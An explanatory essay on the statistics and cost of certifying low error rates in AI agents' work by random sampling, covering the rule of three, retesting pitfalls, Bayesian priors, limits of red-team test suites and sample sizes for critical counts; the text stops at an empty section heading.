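# The Cost of Certifying Very Low Error Rates by Random Sampling

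## Checking a sample of AI work instead of all of it

In random sampling, a reviewer picks items at random from a large body of work, examines each one closely, and draws a conclusion about the whole. Auditors have long used this method to check company accounts, and factories have used it to check finished goods. It also suits the output of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a task by taking many steps on their own, such as running commands, editing code or approving refunds. An expert who checks a random sample of an agent's work and finds no errors can put an upper limit on the error rate across all of that work. How low the limit can go depends on how many items the expert can check.

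### Why expert review is scarce

Software teams have felt the shortage of reviewers first. Review used to keep pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. The software engineer Addy Osmani argued in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that this is no longer true, because an agent writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

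The volumes are large and have grown quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, merged about 2,500 changes a day into its shared code in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure is somewhat high for a typical day. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a company chart with about 17,000 merges a day in early September, nearly seven times the May average, and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

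Single tasks can also be long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents do not finish every task they start. The usual measure of their ability is the "time horizon" tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes 50% of the time. Someone still has to check which of those tasks succeeded.

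Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Among those who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56 percent found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22 percent found it easier. Some 82 percent had used AI for review themselves, and they reported slightly more trouble keeping up than the rest did. Newman and colleagues suspect that long queues push people towards AI review, so the correlation is not evidence that the tools make things worse. It is some evidence that they don't eliminate the queue.

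In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recalls that once most developers had several agents running at a time, the team could move only as quickly as people could review code. The company now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code and relies on automated reviewers for much of the rest. People then check a sample of what the automated reviewers approved.

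### What a random sample can establish

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines audit sampling in its standard *AS 2315* as applying an audit procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account to evaluate some characteristic of the account. Auditors do this because opening every invoice would usually cost more than the extra certainty is worth. Factories inspect a few items from each lot for the same reason. They have to sample when a test destroys the item, such as by blowing a fuse or snapping a bolt, because testing everything would leave nothing to sell.

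Applying the method to AI work requires a few definitions. An **action** is the unit that a reviewer examines and judges acceptable or bad, such as a command, a code change, or a decision. A **batch** is a finished, countable set of N actions from which the reviewer draws the sample. The **process** is the system that produces the actions, including future ones. The **error rate**, written p, is the share of actions that are bad, or the chance that the next one is.

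An error rate means little without its unit. Suppose that 1 command in 10,000 is bad, that a code change takes fifty commands, and that a single bad command spoils the change. If bad commands occur independently of one another, about 1 change in 200 is bad. The error rate per change is then about fifty times the rate per command, even though both describe the same work.

A **clean sample** is a random sample of n actions in which review finds no bad ones. The batch may still contain bad actions that the sample missed by chance, but the reviewer can make this unlikely by checking enough actions. If a reviewer certifies an error rate "below 1 percent" only after 300 clean checks in a row, a process in which 1 action in 100 is bad would pass slightly less than 5 percent of the time, and a worse process would pass less often. The reviewer therefore works at **95 percent confidence**, which means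 that an error rate at or above the stated limit would yield a clean sample at most 5 percent of the time. At this confidence level, certifying an error rate below p takes about 3/p clean checks.

The 5 percent is a property of the procedure and is not the probability that a given certificate is false. If a hundred processes each had an error rate of exactly 1 percent, about five would pass the 300-check test, and all five certificates would be false. To calculate the probability that a given certificate is true, one would also need to know how common good processes are, which one cannot learn from the sample alone.

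Showing that an error rate is very low takes many trials in any field that measures reliability by testing. METR publishes time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success but not at 99 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an accurate 99 percent figure "would require many more tasks". Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design.

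The number of checks needed hardly depends on how much work there is, because the chance that a random draw lands on a bad action depends on the share of actions that are bad, not on how many there are. With 1 action in 100 bad, 300 draws from a batch of 30,000 are about as likely to hit one as 300 draws from a batch of 30 million. The reviewer looks at 1 percent of the first batch and a thousandth of 1 percent of the second, and can state the same upper limit on the error rate for both. Review effort is **sublinear** when it grows more slowly than the amount of work, so that the share reviewed falls as the work grows. For example, review is sublinear if it only doubles when the work quadruples. A sample of fixed size is the extreme case and saves the most effort, because review does not grow at all.

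The arithmetic above works only if the sample is random. Under PCAOB rules, every item should have an opportunity to be selected, but the arithmetic requires that every action have an equal chance and that the selection be made with a random number generator. A reviewer who picks short changes, or changes in familiar code, learns only about those kinds of changes. The human check on automated approvals that Clinton describes is deliberately "risk-weighted", so risky approvals are picked more often. That is a sensible use of scarce attention, but estimating the error rate for all approvals from such a sample requires correcting for the weighting.

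### Certifying and screening

"Review" can mean either certifying or screening, and a random sample works well for the first but barely helps with the second. Certifying means judging the whole from a part, for example to decide whether a batch is good enough to accept or a process is good enough to keep running. Screening means finding and stopping each bad action.

*AS 2315* gives an example that shows how a sample can be used to estimate the total error without finding most of the individual errors. An auditor examines 50 items out of 1,000 and finds that they overstate the account by $3,000. Multiplying by twenty suggests an overstatement of $60,000 in the whole account. The auditor can compare this estimate with the amount of error that would be acceptable, which is most of what a verdict on the account requires. But only the $3,000 of errors found in the sample can be corrected, because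 the other $57,000 or so is in items that nobody has examined.

When an agent produces a large output, a random sample is useful for detecting that a batch contains bad actions but nearly useless for removing them. If 1,000 actions in a batch of a million are bad (an error rate of 0.1 percent), a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of them. But on average it finds only three and misses the other 997. In general, a reviewer who checks a random 0.3 percent of the actions catches about 0.3 percent of the bad ones, and has to check nearly all the actions to catch nearly all the bad ones. Finding one bad action may lead people to repair the process, which helps with later work but doesn't fix the other bad actions already in the batch.

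The two jobs also differ in timing. A verdict can wait until the batch is finished, but a screen has to catch an error before it causes harm. For a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account, that means before the action takes effect.

Until recently, every code change in one of the software company Vercel's largest repositories, over 400 a week, needed a person's approval before merging. But Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that people approved more than half of the changes without comment. The company then had a language model sort changes into high and low risk, and let the low-risk ones merge without a human reviewer. Engineers had to revert (undo) none of the first 671 changes that skipped review. From this Vercel calculated an upper limit of 0.6 percent on the revert rate, below its safety threshold of 1 percent.

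The 0.6 percent is a certificate in the sense used here, but it has two weaknesses. First, the 671 changes were not a random sample of all the changes in the repository, or even of the low-risk ones, because authors could still ask for a review and many did. The limit therefore applies only to the kind of change that people were willing to let through without a review. Second, counting reverts is a poor way to count bad changes, because an error that no one noticed counts as a success.

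Vercel's agent merges 58 percent of some 400 changes a week, or about 230. Even taken at face value, a limit of just under 0.6 percent on the revert rate would allow roughly 70 bad merges a year, and nobody would know in advance which they were. That risk may be worth taking for colours and documentation pages. Few companies would accept it for the code that handles payments, where Vercel still requires a human reviewer.

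### A million actions a year

The costs from here on are for an example organisation whose agents take one million actions a year. An expert needs ten minutes to judge one action and costs $120 an hour, so each check costs $20. To begin with, we assume the expert recognises every bad action they review.

Reviewing everything would then cost $20 million and take about 167,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for around a hundred people. If the organisation relied on engineers who can each spare six to ten hours a week, like the median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues, it would need roughly 350 to 600 of them. A million actions a year is a reasonable assumption. It comes to about 2,700 a day, close to the rate at which Anthropic was merging code in May 2026, before the steepest part of the increase. Ten minutes per review is also an assumption, and it is more than a trivial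 command needs but probably less than a large code change does.

If the organisation accepts a certificate that fewer than 1 percent of the actions are bad, it can get one by checking 300 randomly chosen actions and finding no bad ones. This costs $6,000 and takes fifty hours of expert time. If the agents' output grows tenfold, the cost of full review rises to $200 million, while the certificate still costs $6,000.

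The certificate the organisation bought for $6,000 is compatible with almost 10,000 bad actions in a year's work of a million. If a typical bad action is a clumsy variable name or a slow test, 10,000 of them are a nuisance that nobody would spend $20 million to remove. If one of them could wipe the customer records, the certificate offers very little reassurance. In auditing, the PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong conclusion. It adds that where the balance does not favour accepting some uncertainty, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data". That seldom happens in ordinary accounts, but it may happen more often with agents that can act on live systems. The size of the saving therefore depends on how serious one bad action has to be before a $6,000 sample no longer suffices and the cost rises towards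 $20 million.

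## Why ruling out an error rate of p takes about 3/p clean checks

To get the figure of 300 checks for the $6,000 certificate, the reviewer assumes that the error rate is exactly p, calculates the probability that a random sample would contain no errors, and chooses a sample large enough to make that probability small.

### The derivation

If a share p of actions is bad, a randomly chosen action is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. With 1 action in 100 bad, a sample of 100 is clean 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 only 4.9 percent. A process with a higher error rate passes less often, so it is enough to do the calculation for the lowest rate to be ruled out.

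For 95 percent confidence, the chance of a clean sample has to be 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. At p = 0.01, for instance, it is −0.01005. Putting −p in its place and rounding 2.996 up to 3 leaves

n ≈ 3/p

Rearranging the same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n after n clean checks. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. Both approximations slightly overstate the n required, so the rule never leads a reviewer to check too few actions.

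| Limit on the error rate | 3/p | Exact number of clean checks | Cost at $20 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 29 | $580 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 | $5,980 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | $59,900 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 29,956 | $599,120 |

These figures assume that each draw is independent, but a reviewer who samples a large part of a finite batch needs somewhat fewer checks. The rule is less accurate for small samples but still usable. After 20 clean checks, it gives an upper limit of 15 percent, while the exact value is 13.9 percent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, properly reports such a result as an upper limit. The evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, and the paper gives a limit of 13.9 percent, to compare with a tolerance of 20 percent fixed beforehand.

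People can easily underestimate how often a faulty process looks perfect. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had small language models call a tool repeatedly while the test software made the calls fail at a known rate. At the three lowest rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, Mao ran 90 sequences of 50 calls each, and no call failed. The formula predicts nearly that, since a sequence of 50 calls at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has no failures 95 percent of the time. Sequences at the same rate shared a random seed, so the 90 probably amount to three draws and are weaker confirmation of the formula than their number suggests. Mao had set the failure rates and so knew they were above zero, but a reviewer who saw only the results would have had no sign that the calls could fail.

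### Where the rule came from

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the exact limits for a proportion in 1934, and the rule of three is their one-sided limit for zero events. Doctors learned of the rule from "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by the statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

One of their examples concerned the contrast agents that radiologists inject to make tissue visible. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described 167 patients without a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would also cause no reactions in a group of 167 patients about 78 percent of the time. Ruling out a risk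 as high as the old agent's would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

Twelve years later, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule. Keyhole surgery was spreading fast, and teams were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper applied the rule to well-known published series of gall bladder and appendix operations, none of which had recorded a major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ran from 0.4% to 12%, and the highest corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues called it "premature or even irresponsible" to declare a technique the method of choice based on one such study.

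### Other confidence levels, and samples with errors in them

The 3 in 3/p applies at 95 percent confidence. At any other level, the numerator is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of a false pass that the reviewer will accept, which is 2.3 at 90 percent confidence, 4.6 at 99 percent and 6.9 at 99.9 percent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing AI systems trained by trial and error, uses 90 percent confidence, so it needs about 45 clean runs to certify a failure rate below 5 percent, compared with 59 at 95 percent confidence.

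Raising the confidence level increases the sample much less than lowering the error limit does. Moving from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence makes a false pass fifty times less likely but multiplies the sample by only 2.3. Lowering the limit tenfold multiplies the sample by ten at any confidence level. For the example organisation, certifying a 1 percent limit at 99.9 percent confidence costs about $13,800.

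The rule of three is also one-sided, meaning that it assigns the whole 5 percent to the risk that the true rate lies at or above the limit. A two-sided interval assigns half of it to the opposite risk, which raises the numerator for a clean sample from 3 to 3.7. A reviewer has to choose between the two before looking at the data. For about three years, the online calculator at StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* violated this requirement by treating certain results as a special case, which left its intervals with less than 95 percent coverage for some true rates. Its author reversed the change in August 2007.

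A sample with a bad action in it can still support a certificate, but it must be larger. If there is one bad action, the sample must be large enough that a process with an error rate of p would have only a 5 percent chance of yielding one or none. That chance is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), which equals 0.05 when n is about 4.7/p. The required sample rises to about 6.3/p with two bad actions and 7.8/p with three. For a limit of 1 percent, the exact sample sizes for one, two and three bad actions are 473, 628 and 773 checks.

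### How good a process has to be to pass

The rule sets the sample size so that a process at the limit will almost always fail, but a process better than the limit can often fail too. Suppose the example organisation wants to certify an error rate below 1 percent, and its agents' true rate is a third of that. They make about 3,300 bad actions a year, where the certificate would allow almost 10,000. A reviewer making 299 checks will find one bad action on average, and has only a 37 percent chance of finding none. The organisation will therefore fail to earn the certificate nearly two times in three, even though its claim is true.

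If the true error rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance of passing rises to 74 percent. For a 95 percent chance of passing, the true error rate has to be about one fifty-eighth of the limit, or 1 action in 5,800. An organisation using a zero-error test therefore needs agents with an error rate far below the limit it hopes to report, or it needs to plan for failing the test.

A plan that tolerates a few bad actions is kinder to good processes and equally strict with bad ones. Each plan in this table passes a process at the 1 percent limit no more than 5 percent of the time:

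| Most bad actions for a pass | Checks | Cost | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.33% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | $5,980 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | $9,460 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | $12,560 | 65% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | $15,460 | 74% | 99% |

The clean-sample plan is the cheapest way to certify a given limit, but it is also the most likely to fail agents whose error rate is below that limit. If an agent's true error rate is a tenth of the limit, a plan that costs $3,480 more reduces the chance of wrongly failing it from 26 percent to 8 percent.

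### Why trying again until the sample is clean voids the guarantee

A process at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing on each new sample, so repeating the test after a failure raises its overall chance of passing. That chance is 23 percent over five attempts and slightly better than even over fourteen. With enough attempts, any process that sometimes gets things right will pass.

The attempts also cost less than they seem to, because a reviewer can abandon each one at the first bad action. If 1 action in 100 is bad, a reviewer who restarts the count after every error needs about 1,900 checks on average to reach 299 clean ones in a row. At $20 a check, a false certificate costs about $38,000.

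In a milder version, the reviewer plans 299 checks, finds one bad action, remembers that 473 checks with one error would also be enough, and carries on to 473. Either plan alone passes a process at the limit no more than 5 percent of the time. Switching from one to the other gives the process two ways to pass, which raises the chance to about 7.6 percent. Medical statisticians have known about the general problem for decades. McPherson (1974), in *Statistics*, warned doctors about it in clinical trials whose organisers look at the results more than once as they come in.

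Repairing the agents between attempts differs from plain retrying because each new sample tests a changed process. But if the repairs have no effect, the arithmetic is the same, and the reviewer usually can't tell whether they had any. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 percent risk of a false pass among the attempts in advance. An organisation that allows itself five attempts can run each at 99 percent confidence, which takes 459 clean checks for a 1 percent limit instead of 299. A process at the limit then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing at least one of the five.

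There are also methods that let the tester look at the results after every check. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents one for developers who keep testing a system until they judge it ready for release. It puts an upper limit on the chance that the next task brings out a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and the limit stays valid whenever the developer stops. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, this limit was tighter than the one from a standard method corrected for repeated looks.

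The technique rests on an imaginary bet, shown here in a simplified version for a plain error rate. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is 1 percent or more. Each acceptable action multiplies the money by 1.01, and each bad one multiplies it by 0.01. If the error rate is 1 percent, the gains and losses balance on average, so the game is fair. The chance that a fair game ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long it runs. A gambler who reaches $20 therefore has evidence, at 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent, and may stop there. With no bad actions, this takes 302 clean checks, only three more than the fixed plan. A bad action does not end the test, but recovering the loss takes another 463 clean checks, considerably more than one error adds in a plan that allowed for it from the start.

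### What the limit does not mean

The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, notes beside its list of required sample sizes that "a bound is not a measurement". After 299 clean checks, 1 percent is the highest error rate that the sample does not rule out, but the true rate may be a hundredth of that.

People who need a single best guess need another method, because the raw proportion, zero, is no use to them. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), a bit less than a seventh of the rule-of-three limit. One of their examples is a hospital where 2 of 500 feeding tubes had gone in wrongly, a rate of 0.4 percent. The hospital then required a radiology consultant to review an X-ray of each tube, and the next 125 tubes produced no known complications. The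 rule of three gives a limit of 2.4 percent, and their formula gives an estimate of 0.32 percent, which they read as a reduction in risk. That reading is too generous. At the old rate, a run of 125 tubes would have been free of complications about 60 percent of the time, so the data are only weak evidence of an improvement, which the wide limit reflects but the estimate does not.

Their other complaint, that combining several limits makes the result too pessimistic, is better founded. Suppose ten teams of equal output each pass a 299-check test. Each can claim an error rate below 1 percent, and averaging the ten limits gives 1 percent for the whole organisation. But pooling the checks gives 2,990 clean ones, which support a limit of 0.1 percent.

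The probability that a process is good once it has passed depends partly on how common good processes are, so it can differ from the test's 95 percent confidence level. Suppose that of 100 processes, 90 are bad, with an error rate of 1 percent, and ten are good, with a rate of 0.1 percent. A 299-check test passes about 4.5 of the bad ones and 7.4 of the good ones, so 38 percent of the processes that pass are bad. If the same test is used on ten bad processes and 90 good ones, fewer than 1 percent of those that pass are bad.

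After n clean checks, the 95 percent limit on the number of errors in the next n actions is four, even though the limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the mistaken use of three through the literature and recommend a "Rule of Four" in its place. To see why, suppose two samples of equal size from the same process contain four bad actions between them. Each is equally likely to fall in either sample, so the probability that all four fall in the second, leaving the first clean, is 1/16, or 6.25 percent. That is too high to rule out at 95 percent confidence. With five bad actions, the probability is 1/32, or about 3 percent, which is low enough to rule out.

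### The Bayesian reading, and the case against caution

The interpretation so far is frequentist, so it treats the error rate as fixed but unknown. Bayesian statistics instead assigns probabilities to the possible error rates. This requires a prior, which is the distribution over those rates before any checks. The results of the checks then update the prior.

The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean checks, the probability of each rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, the expected error rate is 1/(n + 2), and 95 percent of the probability lies below about 3/(n + 1). For 299 clean checks, the expected rate is 0.33 percent and the 95 percent point is 0.99 percent. So with this prior we can say that the error rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent probability, and this bound is practically the same as the frequentist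 one.

The agreement with the rule of three depends on the prior. A uniform prior puts half its weight on error rates above 50 percent, which nobody believes of an agent already in use. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compared it with other priors that statisticians also regard as neutral. After ten clean observations, the 95 percent point ranged from almost zero to 23.8 percent, depending on the prior. Tuyl and colleagues count the uniform prior's agreement with the rule of three in its favour, but Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero and that analysts should choose one that reflects what they know.

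The prior assumption in the contrast-agent case was that the new agent was on average as risky as the old one, with a 95 percent chance that its risk was under 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk fell to 0.022 percent, and there was a 95 percent chance that the risk was under 0.11 percent, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit.

Their case against deliberately cautious limits comes from a newborn screening programme. The test had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives when it returned its first positive, for Casey, the daughter of one of the three authors. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so her chance of having it depended almost entirely on the test's false-positive rate. Using the rule-of-three limit of 3/13,000 as that rate would have put her chance of being ill at a little under 2 percent. Their own estimate,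 which combined the test's record with expert opinion, was a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which gave 5.3 percent. The "conservative" figure therefore made illness look about a third as likely. "It is better to be candid than conservative", they write. The same problem arises when an automated monitor that has never raised a false alarm flags an agent's action, because overestimating the monitor's false-alarm rate makes the action look more likely to be harmless.

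This is right as advice about making decisions, because someone weighing consequences needs an expected rate or a whole distribution, and a worst-case figure fed into a longer calculation can bias the result in either direction. But a certificate often passes from a party that wants approval to one that has to grant it, and the party seeking approval would happily supply the prior. The contrast-agent calculation shows the danger. Its 95 percent point is below the old agent's known risk, even though the old agent would itself have passed the same trial 78 percent of the time. Nearly all of that reassurance came from the prior. The rule of three requires no agreement about prior beliefs, and its guarantee on false passes holds whatever the true rate is. It makes sense to use the limit for certification and the estimate for decisions, as long as nobody substitutes one for the other.

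### What AI safety test suites can certify

AI developers use clean samples in much the same way. They put a fixed set of harmful requests to a model, count the harmful answers, and cite a low or zero count as evidence of safety. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) worked out what a clean result on eight widely used test suites would establish. The largest suite has 2,100 items, and AdvBench, one of the two most widely cited, has 520.

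Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. Zero in 2,100 puts it below 0.14 percent. Seven of the eight suites reach the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1 percent, and none reaches the 2,995 needed for 0.1 percent. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would get through AdvBench with a perfect score 59 percent of the time. Kaur tabulates the chance of a clean result for a range of cases, including these:

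| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Kaur also measures how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs, without assuming a prior. The measure is how much likelier a clean result is if the harm rate is half of p than if it is p. For p = 1 percent and 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times likelier at the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. For p = 0.1 percent, it is only 1.3 times likelier, so a reader who began at even odds would end at about 57 to 43 in favor of the lower rate.

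These numbers make the suites look more informative than they are, for two reasons. Many prompts are variants of one another, so 520 of them provide less information than 520 independent trials. The prompts are also not a random sample of what users ask. Kaur compared two of the suites with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, so a suite of attacks might still resemble real attacks. Unless a suite's prompts represent what users send, a clean result limits the error rate only on prompts like those in the suite. Two of the eight suites do not measure harmful answers. One mainly tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz.

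Published results often lack the numbers needed to apply the rule. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. That result, in the 2023 model card for Claude 2, was four failures among 328 prompts. But Anthropic had drawn five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not include the number of harmful answers, which readers would need to calculate the rate that matters to users, the rate per answer.

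More prompts would help with rates around 1 in 1,000, where a few thousand are enough. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a clean result would take 299,572 independent prompts, more than 140 times as many as the largest of the eight suites contains. For harms much rarer than 1 in 1,000, Kaur advises developers to stop enlarging the suites and look for other evidence, such as the results of attacks by skilled people who would very probably succeed against an unsafe model and fail against a safe one.

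## How the sample grows with the amount of work

About 3,000 clean checks can certify an error rate below 0.1 percent, whether the agents took a hundred thousand actions or a hundred million. But 0.1 percent is 100 bad actions in the first case and 100,000 in the second, and an organisation that has to repair the damage may care more about the number than the rate. It then needs to set a **critical count**, D, the smallest number of bad actions in a batch that would be unacceptable. How large D can be depends on how much harm each bad action does. D and the batch size together determine the required sample size.

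### The chance of missing every bad action

A reviewer who has judged an action sets it aside and draws the next one from those that remain. Statisticians call this sampling without replacement. Suppose that a batch of N actions contains D bad ones and that the reviewer checks n actions at random. The first bad action escapes if it lies among the N − n actions that the reviewer leaves unread, which has probability 1 − n/N. If it does escape, it takes up one of the unread places, so the second bad action has a slightly smaller chance of escaping, 1 − n/(N − 1). The chance that all D escape is a product of D such factors, none of them larger than the first:

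chance of a clean sample ≤ (1 − n/N)^D

If the reviewer checks half the batch, for example, a single bad action escapes half the time, and five bad actions all escape about 1 time in 32. For 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05, which gives

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derived this formula for election officials who have only a pocket calculator. It never gives too small a sample. Replacing N with N − (D − 1)/2 makes it almost exact, and they proved that at 95 percent confidence this version exceeds the minimum by no more than 1.5 checks before rounding. One of their examples is a county with 400 precincts in which ten corrupted precincts could change the result. The officials need to check 103 precincts, while the rule of three gives 120.

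Under the formula, the share of the batch to review depends only on D. The table applies the formula to the example organisation's million actions a year, at $20 a check, and also shows the sample the rule of three would require.

| Critical count (D) | Share to review | Checks in a million actions | Cost | Rule of three (3N/D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 | $19.0 million | 3,000,000 |
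| 2 | 78% | 776,000 | $15.5 million | 1,500,000 |
| 3 | 63% | 632,000 | $12.6 million | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 | $5.2 million | 300,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 | $590,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,990 | $59,800 | 3,000 |

In the first row, the batch contains a single bad action, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. A reviewer therefore has to read 95 percent of the batch to have a 95 percent chance of finding that action, and the whole batch to be certain.

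A small critical count also makes a clean sample hard to obtain. With D = 10, a batch with one bad action is well within the limit, but the reviewer will find that action 26 percent of the time. A batch with nine bad actions is also acceptable, but the sample will include at least one of them 93 percent of the time. Aslam and colleagues expect officials who find a bad precinct to begin a wider investigation, so the 26 percent of the batch listed in the table is the minimum a reviewer will have to read.

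### Why the rule of three can ask for more checks than there are actions

If D of N actions are bad, the error rate is p = D/N, and the sample size 3/p equals 3N/D. When D is less than 3, this is larger than the whole batch. This happens because the formula assumes that draws are independent, which allows the reviewer to draw the same action again. A reviewer who drew at random a million times from a million actions, returning each one before the next draw, would never see about 37 percent of them. A 95 percent chance of seeing one particular action takes about three million such draws, most of them repeats.

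Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, used this to correct the sample size. He calculated that a sample of 3N/D draws would contain about N × (1 − e^(−3/D)) different items, and proposed checking that many items once each. Three million draws from a million actions include about 950,000 different ones, which matches the first row of the table. Rivest had only intuition and computer experiments to support the correction, but he proved it in the later paper with Aslam and Popa.

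The simple rule is still good enough when the sample is a small part of the batch. It overstates the number of checks required by 16 percent at D = 10 and by less than 2 percent at D = 100.

### How the sample grows

Suppose an organisation starts with a batch of 10,000 actions and a critical count of 10, which is also a rate of 0.1 percent. The reviewer needs about 2,590 checks. What happens as the batch grows depends on what the organisation does with D:

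| Actions in the batch (N) | D stays at 10 | D grows with the square root of N (10, 32, 100) | D stays at 0.1% of N (10, 100, 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,590 | 2,590 | 2,590 |
| 100,000 | 25,900 | 8,940 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 259,000 | 29,500 | 2,990 |

With a fixed critical count, the reviewer always reads about 26 percent of the work, so a hundredfold increase in work requires a hundredfold increase in review. With a fixed tolerable rate, the sample rises from about 2,600 to 3,000 and then stops growing. If D grows with the square root of N, the sample does too, apart from a small correction when N is small, so a hundredfold increase in work requires a little over ten times as much review.

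All three columns follow from n ≈ 3N/D, which holds well once D is larger than about 10. If D grows in proportion to N^a, the sample grows in proportion to N^(1−a). The sample therefore grows more slowly than the work only when a is above zero, which means the organisation tolerates more bad actions as the work grows. In the last column, an organisation that would reject a small batch with 10 bad actions accepts a large one with up to 999. At $20 a check, this saves about $5.1 million a year for a million actions, the difference between the first and last columns.

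### One long task

The steps of a single long task also form a batch, whose critical count is the number of bad steps that would spoil the result. Suppose an agent sorts 10,000 customer complaints by cause. A few dozen misfiled complaints hardly change the totals, and an agent that sorts 100,000 can misfile ten times as many with the same effect. If the totals become misleading once 1 percent of the complaints are misfiled, a reviewer needs 294 clean checks for the shorter task and 298 for the longer one.

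A long calculation in which every result feeds into the next is different. One wrong step makes the answer wrong, whether the calculation has a thousand steps or a hundred thousand, so D is always 1. At ten minutes a check, the hours of review come to:

| Steps in the task | 1% of steps must be bad to spoil it | Ten bad steps spoil it | One bad step spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 | 43 | 158 |
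| 10,000 | 49 | 431 | 1,583 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 4,314 | 15,833 |

A task that can tolerate nine bad steps needs nearly three-quarters less review, but review time still grows in proportion to the task's length. Review time grows more slowly than task length only if longer tasks can tolerate more bad steps than shorter ones.

Whether it does depends on how the steps are connected. When the items are separate, as the complaints are, an error in one doesn't affect the others. In software, a mistake in the layout of one screen affects only that screen, while a mistake in a shared library can break everything that uses it. Agents can also catch some of their own mistakes by running tests or returning to earlier work, and a repaired step no longer counts as bad. But these repairs change how review grows only if the number of uncorrected errors a task can contain and still succeed rises with its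 length.

An organisation that runs many long tasks can sample whole tasks instead of single steps. Suppose the million actions a year belong to 10,000 tasks of 100 steps each, one bad step ruins a task, and the organisation can tolerate just under 1 percent of tasks being ruined. A reviewer can choose 294 tasks at random and read every step, which takes 29,400 checks and costs $588,000. The cost barely changes if the agents take on ten times as many tasks, but it rises tenfold if each task becomes ten times as long.

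### Large and small consignments

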